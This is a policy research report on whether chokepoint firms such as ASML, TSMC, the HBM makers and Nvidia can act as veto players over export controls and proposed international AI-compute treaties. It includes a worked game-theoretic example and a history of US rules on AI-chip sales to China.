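# Chip and Equipment Companies as Veto Players in International Compute Governance

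## Which companies does AI computing power depend on, and what rules apply to them?

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or checking the chips that provide its computing power, or "compute". Governments do this today mostly through export controls. Researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further, with inspectors in data centres and a register of every advanced chip's location. Both approaches depend on a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the only machines that can print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and three other companies make the special memory those processors need for AI work. These are chokepoint firms, meaning that the AI chip supply chain needs their products and cannot soon replace them. A chokepoint firm might be able to block or weaken rules that governments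 want. Whether it can depends partly on how hard it is to replace and which countries' laws apply to it.

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because they are information, which can be copied at almost no cost, and inspectors can't count the copies. Compute is easier to regulate because it relies on chips, which are made in known factories and have to be bought, shipped, powered and cooled. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread one training run over many sites and a covert site may be hard to spot.

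*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives figures on how hard it is to find existing chips. The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The compute needed for a dangerous capability may also fall over time, which would let more people break a rule with smaller clusters that are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first, while tracking new chips from the factory should in principle keep working at any compute threshold. Enforcement would therefore depend more on the factories and the companies that own them.

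### One chip, from design to data centre

Engineers lay out the billions of transistors in an AI chip with electronic design automation software, most of which comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, and a division of Germany's Siemens. Nvidia, also Californian, is the largest designer of AI chips. It accounts for the vast majority of them, according to the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book against building superintelligence. AMD sells a direct alternative, and Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own chips. Nvidia is less dominant among the biggest buyers. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025 because of its in-house chips, called TPUs.

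Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC. The foundry builds the circuit up layer by layer on a silicon wafer. A lithography machine, usually ASML's, prints the pattern of each layer, and other companies' machines handle the remaining steps. Applied Materials is strong in machines that deposit thin films, Lam Research in machines that etch them away, and KLA in machines that inspect the result. All three are American. Tokyo Electron, from Japan, leads in machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it.

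TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 73% two years later, according to the market tracker Counterpoint Research. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90% for advanced nodes, the newest generations of manufacturing process.

The processor then needs fast memory right beside it. TSMC places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI identifies CoWoS capacity as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC makes the processor about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before, so the memory has to be available by then.

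Three companies make HBM, and their ranking changes quickly. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% while SK Hynix's fell from 58% to 50%, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). In October, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein derived it from South Korean export statistics. Still, buyers can evidently move a lot of business between these suppliers within months. They have no comparable supplier outside the three, two of which are South Korean.

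Server builders mount the packaged chips on boards, which go to data centres. The table lists each stage of the chain and its home government. The table's foundry figure comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), which covers the ten largest foundries and ranks Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%.

| Stage | Main companies | Home government | Position in the market |
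|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States; Germany for Siemens | The three supply most of the market |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States | Nvidia leads, with several rivals |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% of EUV machines; most DUV immersion machines |
| Lithography optics | Zeiss | Germany | All mirrors for EUV machines |
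| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan for Tokyo Electron | Each leads in different steps |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026; about 90% at advanced nodes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (rounded) |

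### Which of them could the industry replace?

A large market share is weak evidence that a company is irreplaceable, since customers may simply prefer it. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, uses a stricter standard. A chokepoint product has few substitutes, high barriers to entry, and no easy way round it. (Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, drew on interviews with former American and Dutch officials.)

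The first case is ASML, and applying the tests to it requires knowing roughly what its machines do. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern from a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and are used for process generations from "40 nanometre" down to "7 nanometre", names that no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and are used for the "5 nanometre" generation and below, which includes most AI chips. EUV light is hard to make and steer. To produce it, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors, which only Zeiss makes,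 instead of lenses.

On EUV, ASML passes all three tests. It has no competitor. Estimates of the technology's development cost run to tens of billions of dollars, and engineers whom ASML stations at its customers' plants hold much of the skill needed to run the machines. Patents raised the barrier to entry further. In the late 1990s ASML joined an American research consortium in which Intel was the main backer, while trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, becoming the only lithography firm with access to the American patents. Canon has spent years on an alternative, nanoimprint, which physically stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but nobody has yet made stamps that last well enough at these sizes.

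ASML is less clearly a veto player in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, because Nikon sells competing immersion machines. DUV can also partly substitute for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, since a chipmaker without EUV can still make 7-nanometre chips.

TSMC and the memory makers fall in between. Samsung and Intel are technical rivals to TSMC. Both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they lack TSMC's volume, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to its CoWoS packaging at comparable scale or yield. No single HBM maker passes the first test, because the other two are substitutes, but the three together do.

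Nvidia is the easiest of these companies to replace. Its rivals' chips already run a large part of the world's AI work, and a big customer can commission its own design instead. Broadcom, which does much of that custom work, began shipping a processor in February 2026 that combines four compute dies with six HBM modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A customer that leaves Nvidia therefore still depends on the companies that supply advanced fabrication and HBM. TrendForce reports that AI orders kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. If Nvidia stopped selling, other designers could take over its production slots at TSMC, with some delay while customers moved their software, but no other manufacturer has nearly enough capacity to replace TSMC.

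These tests measure how badly others need a company's product but leave out what the company itself needs. ASML needs a good deal from the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and its machines use American-designed chips throughout. US export law applies to such parts.

### How American rules reach foreign machines

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given country or customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licences for chips and chipmaking tools. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the American controls into four kinds. The first applies to listed items, and the second to particular customers, such as the Chinese companies on the department's Entity List. The third applies to uses, such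 as making advanced chips, whatever the item. The fourth applies to services. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when no American product is involved.

Two more rules extend American law to goods made abroad. The de minimis rule covers foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, ordinarily 25% for most destinations. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set the threshold at 0% for a class of lithography machines, if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips. It defined the class by wavelength and by overlay, the precision with which a machine lines up each new layer on the last. The class included ASML's NXT:1980i, a DUV immersion machine built in the Netherlands. Any American content was now enough for the rule to apply, so ASML needed US permission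 to send the machine to such a customer in China. Dylan describes the result as US jurisdiction over Dutch technology. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted a control with the same technical limits, and the American control ceased to apply.

The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or were made with equipment that is. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip, and counted any chip made on American machines as American-origin. CSIS interprets this definition as covering "effectively all chips on earth", so on paper the rule applies to nearly all advanced chipmaking tools.

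Former US officials told Dylan that they worried about foreign companies designing American parts out of their products, which would leave the foreign direct product rule with nothing to apply to. After the first controls of October 2022, American officials said that these would lose effect over time unless other countries joined. US allies can restrict exports on their own authority, as the Netherlands and Japan both did in 2023, but CSIS found that none of them has a meaningful equivalent of the rule. China, by contrast, now has legal authority for controls that apply outside its borders, so a chokepoint firm may face two governments claiming authority over the same shipment.

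Older multilateral export-control agreements offer little help. About forty states use the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members add items by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, can block an addition. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out controls directed against any one state.

### Where international agreements stand in December 2026

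No treaty governs AI chips. There are only national export controls, which are partly aligned, and a growing number of proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of the more detailed proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production, which would require records or access from TSMC and its peers. Three call for inspections inside fabrication plants. Only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and the same two would cap chip output. The draft on If Anyone Builds It uses supply as an inducement to join, since only members could buy chips and chipmaking machines. Its rules on machines would be stricter than those on chips, because a country might join, build up an industry and then withdraw.

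Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitoring production is feasible today, and that in the worst case governments could halt it, because so few plants and suppliers exist. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would include a company's refusal to cooperate. Because there are so few firms, each refusal would also matter more.

The closest thing to a recent international agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, a declaration on evaluating advanced models, accountability and incident reporting. No company that sells chips or chipmaking equipment signed it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Of the signatories, Microsoft is the closest to a chip company,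 since it designs some processors for its own data centres. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists the Japanese developer Sakana AI and leaves the text open to new endorsements.

Among the governments with a chokepoint firm at home, the Netherlands signed the declaration, and the Dutch list of signatories also includes Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) also notes the absence of China, Google and Meta. The declaration does not mention chips or computing power. The Dutch version includes verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves that word out of the same sentence.

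## When does a company count as a veto player?

The Paris declaration contains no duties for chip companies, so it did not need their signatures, and none signed. A treaty that relied on TSMC's production records, however, might not work if TSMC withheld them. Political scientists call an actor with this kind of power a veto player, but they developed the term for presidents, parliaments and coalition parties rather than companies.

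*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is needed to change existing policy, the status quo. It distinguishes two types. Institutional veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate, get their position from a constitution. Partisan veto players are parties in a governing coalition, whose partners need their support.

The policies that every veto player would prefer to the status quo form the "winset". The winset shrinks as veto players multiply or their preferences move further apart, and when it is small, only small changes are possible. Counting veto players can mislead, though, because an actor whose preferences lie between those of the others will not block anything they would all accept. Adding such an actor leaves the winset unchanged, which Tsebelis calls absorption.

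It also matters who makes the proposals. An agenda setter, an actor that can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, will choose the policy it likes best among those the others would accept. An actor with only a veto can keep the status quo but not improve on it. Tsebelis found this weakness in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes of the plebs fall into contempt because they can only protest by veto. A chip company with a veto could stop export rules from getting tighter, but it would have to persuade others to loosen them.

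Companies have neither type of vote, so a strict reading of Tsebelis's definition excludes them. Nvidia has no seat in Congress, ASML is not a party in the Dutch coalition, and treaties take effect when states ratify them. But the definition depends on whose agreement a change requires, and some changes require work that only one company can do.

### Lobbying, holding out and structural power

Most of the ways companies influence governments are not vetoes. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade the people who decide. If it fails, the government adopts the rule and the rule still works. Even well-funded lobbying often fails. An American Affairs article describes Mark A. Smith's study of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a top spender on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Companies do better on subjects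 that voters ignore, which probably include much of chip regulation.

A holdout is a party that withholds cooperation a joint scheme needs, either to stop the scheme or to be paid for joining. The usual example is the last landowner on the route of a railway, who may not object to the railway itself. Tsebelis leaves such payments out of his analysis, because almost any outcome becomes acceptable once actors can trade favours. A holdout's motive matters to governments because they can buy out a company that wants money, but may be unwilling to pay enough to win over one that expects a rule to ruin its main market.

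Structural power is the influence a company has, even without lobbying, because governments depend on its investment or output. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* summarises the classic account, Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). Business people decide much of what happens to jobs, prices and growth, and a slump can bring down a government, so officials favour business without anyone having "bribed, duped, or pressured" them. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg. Ministers met its chief executive, Elon Musk, and faced a long list of tasks for the project, including building access roads and moving a railway station. Tesla still had to go through the permit procedure, and production planned for July 2021 slipped into the following year.

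Lindblom counted the privileged position of business among the veto powers in a democracy, and thought it the most important of them. It should still be distinguished from a veto, because a government that drops a rule for fear of losing investment has made a choice, and the rule might have worked. A veto is stronger because the rule will fail even if the government goes ahead with it.

Governments also have structural power over companies. Culpepper (2017), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that earlier writers struggled to explain why business lost so many political battles, and recommends thinking in terms of mutual dependence. Culpepper's 2016 blog post, *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, gives the example of banks. Governments had to rescue the biggest ones in the financial crisis, but those that earn most of their money in the United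 States depend on American regulators leaving them alone. Some states can also play companies off against each other, which would be easier with the three HBM makers than with ASML, a single supplier.

Dylan quotes Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, who used "structural power" more broadly to mean "the power to decide how things shall be done". States can have this power too. Dylan argues that the United States has it over the chip industry, because American companies dominate chip design and nearly every other stage includes American content.

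### Does the company or the state hold the chokepoint?

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the best-known account of how governments use chokepoints, also builds on Strange's work. It argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can later use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, the chokepoint effect. The state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States, for example, could collect data from its internet companies but had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off.

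Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier like a telephone company, and resisted government pressure for much of the decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made the subpoenas hard to resist, and it secretly supplied records for years.

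Governments later used SWIFT to shut Iran out of international banking. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the European Union banned financial messaging services to the targeted Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. In 2018 the United States threatened sanctions again, this time against the EU's wishes, and SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions. It said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

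SWIFT refused a government's request for its data in 1992 but gave way in 2001, even though it had become harder to replace as more banks came to depend on it. The difference was how badly the government wanted the data and which legal tools it was willing to use. SWIFT's earlier refusal was a conditional veto, a power to block that lasts only while a government would rather accept the refusal than override it.

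Farrell and Newman assign the power over hubs to states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, uses a looser definition that covers any "actor" able to exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage, which could include a company. The SWIFT record mostly supports Farrell and Newman. SWIFT controlled the hub from day to day but gave way whenever a determined state had enough legal reach. However, a subpoena that could extract SWIFT's existing records would be much less useful to a government that wanted a company to invent something.

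### Three tests

A company can count as a veto player over a particular rule if it passes three tests:

1. Necessity: the rule fails without the company's cooperation.
2. Ability to refuse: the company can say no without breaking the law or ruining itself.
3. Cost of override: forcing the company, or working around it, would cost states more than settling for a rule it accepts.

Whether a company's agreement is necessary depends on what the rule demands. Customs officers and courts can enforce a ban on selling a machine to some country without the company's agreement. A rule that requires new security features in chips, or accurate production records, depends on the company's staff doing the work well. So the same company may have a veto over a verification scheme but not over a sales ban. A refusal also matters less when other companies can supply the same product, so a single HBM maker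 would find it harder than TSMC to block a scheme by refusing.

A company's ability to refuse depends on both law and commercial pressure. SWIFT could not legally refuse in 2012, when the EU's regulation barred it from serving the banks. In 2018 it faced conflicting laws and could have cited one government's rules against another's, but it gave in to the government that could hurt it more.

According to Dylan, a state can get leverage from a chokepoint only if losing the product would hurt the other side more than the state itself, and if the state can withstand retaliation for some time. Companies will usually find these conditions harder to meet than states do, because they have to keep earning. If TSMC stopped making AI chips to protest against a treaty, it would lose much of its own business. Refusing to hand over customer records would hurt it far less, so governments would find that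 threat easier to believe.

The consequences of overriding a company's veto include lost output, legal fights and the time engineers need to build a workaround, and some appear years later. Farrell and Newman warn that states fearing coercion will try to leave the networks that expose them to it, and that companies may do the same. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government began to rethink its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

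The difficulty of overriding a company's refusal depends largely on its home government. That government is a veto player over any treaty that cannot work without its membership. If the company refuses on its own, its government can order it to comply. If the government backs the refusal, other states have to regulate the company from abroad, which would probably cause a quarrel with an ally. Only the United States is well equipped to do this, through its foreign direct product rule.

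A company and its government can also differ on what to refuse. In 2018 Europe's governments wanted Iran's banks to stay connected to SWIFT, but SWIFT disconnected them. The reverse happened for a time with ASML, which sold more to China than the Dutch government expected. When a government refuses something that would hurt its chokepoint firm, the refusal should be attributed to the firm only if the government would otherwise have agreed.

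### A worked example

An invented example shows how the tests fit together. The strictness of a rule on AI chips is measured from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban), and the existing rule is at 20. State A wants 80, state B wants 50 and the company wants 30. Of any two rules, each prefers the one closer to its ideal.

If only the two states have to agree, they can replace the existing rule of 20 with anything between 20 and 80. B sets the upper limit because its ideal is 50, and a rule above 80 would be further from that than the existing rule is. If the company must agree as well, the limit drops to 40, because the company's ideal is 30. If A makes the proposals, it will propose 40 and get it. A company whose ideal was 60 would make no difference, because it would accept everything that B accepts. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it means that a chokepoint firm that broadly shares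 governments' aims does little to limit what they can agree on.

The states can now override the company, but each incurs a loss if they do. The table adds this loss to each state's distance from its ideal.

| Outcome | Loss to state A | Loss to state B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule of 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Company's best offer of 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Override to 50, at a cost of 15 each | 45 | 15 |
| Override to 50, at a cost of 5 each | 35 | 5 |

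At an override cost of 15, B prefers the company's best offer, because even an override that set the rule at B's ideal would leave B worse off. A would accept that cost for a rule stricter than 55, but it can't override the company without B. At a cost of 5, both states prefer any override that sets the rule between 45 and 55 to the company's best offer.

The company loses its veto once the cost of an override falls below 10, the distance between its best offer and B's ideal. B, the less ambitious state, decides the outcome, so a company that wants to keep its veto should worry more about B than about A. The veto also depends on who bears the cost. If A alone bore the cost of 15, both states would gain from an override that set the rule between 55 and 60.

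A company that expects an override can do better by compromising first. If the cost of an override is 5, the company could agree to 45. B would then be 5 points from its ideal, no worse off than after an override, and would have no reason to use one. From outside, this would look like voluntary cooperation. Governments may therefore benefit considerably from having an override even if they never use it.

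The model assumes that everyone knows the costs. In practice the company knows its own technology best and has a motive to exaggerate them. If it convinced B that an override would cost 15 when the true figure was 5, it would keep the rule at 40 instead of 45. Bernhagen and Bräuninger's *Structural Power and Public Policy* models this kind of problem, in which politicians hear a company's warnings and must either change their plans or override the company.

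The model also leaves out delay. While the parties argue, the existing rule stays at 20 and the company keeps selling, so a refusal that fails after two years may still have been worth making. The model doesn't allow for payments either. If the two states could offer the company something worth 10 points, contributing 5 each, it would accept a rule of 50. Both states would then do better than the 40 they would otherwise get, without an override.

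If a scheme needs several companies, the one that wants the loosest rule sets the limit. Adding a company with an ideal of 25 would cut the range to between 20 and 30. Companies that can replace one another limit the rule less, because each refusal matters less. Real rules also differ in more than strictness. A company might accept tight limits on sales but reject inspectors in its factories.

### Does this stretch the term too far?

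A political scientist could object that a company's bargaining power is not a veto in Tsebelis's sense. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, ties veto power to unanimity rules and finds it hard to identify veto players even among parties and parliaments. Identifying them among companies is harder still, because no constitution specifies them in advance. An analyst could wait to see which company got its way and then declare that it had a veto, which would explain nothing. Counting anyone who can obstruct a rule would also make the category too broad, since it would include the electricians who wire data centres.

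The three tests deal with part of this. An analyst applies them to one rule at a time and can do so before knowing the outcome. Electricians fail the necessity test because others can do the job. In the literature, a veto player doesn't need a constitutional role either. A textbook chapter also titled *Veto Players* accepts that some emerge from the political process, although its example is coalition parties. *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, a study of telecommunications in OECD countries, found that the simple veto player model did not explain the pattern of reforms. A version that separated two types of veto player explained it much better, and the way interest groups were organised also helped to explain the results. These findings are a reason to look beyond the actors with votes and not to expect much from a count of veto players alone.

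Formal vetoes can be conditional too. The American president has a veto even though Congress can override it with a two-thirds vote in each house. But the Constitution specifies what that override requires, whereas governments would have to estimate what it would take to override a chip company.

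## How far has Nvidia changed the rules on selling AI chips?

Between October 2022 and January 2026, US policy on selling AI chips to China moved a long way in the direction Nvidia wanted, even though a ban on sales to one country can work without the seller's agreement and so should give Nvidia no veto. The first rules kept China from buying the A100, then the standard chip for AI work. The January 2026 rules allow case-by-case sales of the H200, which does about three times as much arithmetic per second. Nvidia lobbied against the limits for much of that time, but it lost several of the fights, and the White House had its own reasons to loosen the rules.

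### Designing to the threshold

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and it intended to refuse nearly all applications. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), President Joe Biden's staff spent two years preparing the controls and knew they might hurt Nvidia's sales. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

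The rule required a licence for a chip that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 met both thresholds. It does 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

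Nvidia therefore had to lower only one of the two numbers. By early November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it also slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. Slow links matter mainly when thousands of chips train one model together, and good engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

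On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which caught the A800 and the H800. The department also added a measure called performance density, processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips instead. A chip scoring below 4,800 needed a licence or advance notice to the department if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

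Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of 2,368, only 32 points below the first limit. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the second limit.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from 2022 |
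| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Sold until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Sold until April 2025, licensed from August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The H20 can do about a seventh as much arithmetic as the H100, but its memory is faster. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 is better at that job than its arithmetic suggests. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI work, she would control it the very next day. The Commerce Department took sixteen months to stop the H20. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China, including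 Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion, or 13% of its total, though some of that came from products other than AI chips.

None of this loosened the rules. Nvidia complied with them, and the government tightened them each time. But the redesigned chips gave the company months of sales that officials had meant to prevent, and in the H20's case more than a year. An international agreement that defined chips by thresholds would have the same weakness, and it would probably be slower to fix because its members would have to negotiate each change, while the Commerce Department can rewrite a limit by itself.

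### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It is the closest any government has come to a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Earlier controls had covered China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

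Eighteen allies could buy AI chips freely, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where all the foreign chokepoint firms are based. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. The remaining countries, which make up most of the world, each had a cap of 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Large cloud companies from the favoured countries could apply for a status that exempted them from the caps. To keep it, they had to hold at least 75% of their AI computing power in the favoured countries and no more than 7% in any other country. The rule also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful unpublished models.

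Like the treaty proposals, the scheme depended on someone counting chips by country, and Nvidia and its customers held most of that information. But other governments had no say in the scheme, and the United States could change or drop it at will.

Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day it came out and praised the first Trump administration's approach to technology, as Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls* (2025) reported. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the second Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule.

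The change of president explains the rule's withdrawal better than Nvidia's lobbying does. Biden's officials had heard the same objections and gone ahead. Other companies, including Oracle and Microsoft, had also objected, and the European Commission had objected because the caps applied to some EU members. The Commerce Department said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the day of the announcement, Donald Trump was in Saudi Arabia promoting sales of American technology, which a cap of 50,000 chips would have hindered. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped, but the rule would have been at serious risk even without it.

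### The H20 stopped and allowed, then the H200

The new administration at first tightened the rules on Nvidia's sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. On the same day the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so the department was again controlling the feature that Nvidia had left strong. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders. It had expected $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, according to S&P Global.

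In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips in return for the licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raised legal doubts about this deal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for export licences. Former officials also worried that the government was trading national security decisions for money or concessions.

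On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule allowed case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many chips as it sells to American customers. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing, which avoids a tax on exports.

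The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for stronger chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But the score of the most powerful chip Nvidia could hope to sell in China rose from 2,368 to about 15,800. No earlier change had loosened the controls nearly as much.

### What Nvidia spent and what it argued

Nvidia spent little on lobbying until recently. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. A year later its quarterly spending was close to $1 million. Legis1, which tracks lobbying in Washington, puts the figure at $1.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, about twelve times the early 2024 total.

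The industry's trade body spent more. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Semiconductor Industry Association ran a nearly $10.5 million campaign to persuade lawmakers to preserve technology sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct it. Sources told CBS News that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The association represents many companies, so the full sum can't be attributed to Nvidia.

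The whole $10.5 million campaign equals about three hours of sales at the $8 billion a quarter that Nvidia had expected from the H20. If spending decided the outcome, Nvidia could have spent far more. Its direct access to Trump and Lutnick was probably worth more than the money.

The company made two main arguments. One was that sales to China pay for research that keeps American chips ahead. Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, a figure that also appears in *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* (2025). This argument looks weak now, because a lack of cash is evidently not holding back the company's research. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% on the year before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders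 in the same quarter. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China.

The other argument was that a ban helps Huawei. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei may then sell its chips with that software to the rest of the world. Huang made a version of this argument to the Senate in December 2026. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) lists as its first principle that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

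This argument is harder to dismiss, because Chinese companies did turn to domestic chips as Nvidia's became scarce. But it depends on Beijing letting Nvidia keep the market, and events in 2025 and 2026 suggest it would not. Huawei's output also depends on how many advanced chips China's factories can make and how much HBM Huawei can get. While both are limited, Nvidia's sales to China probably add to the country's computing power and replace few Huawei chips.

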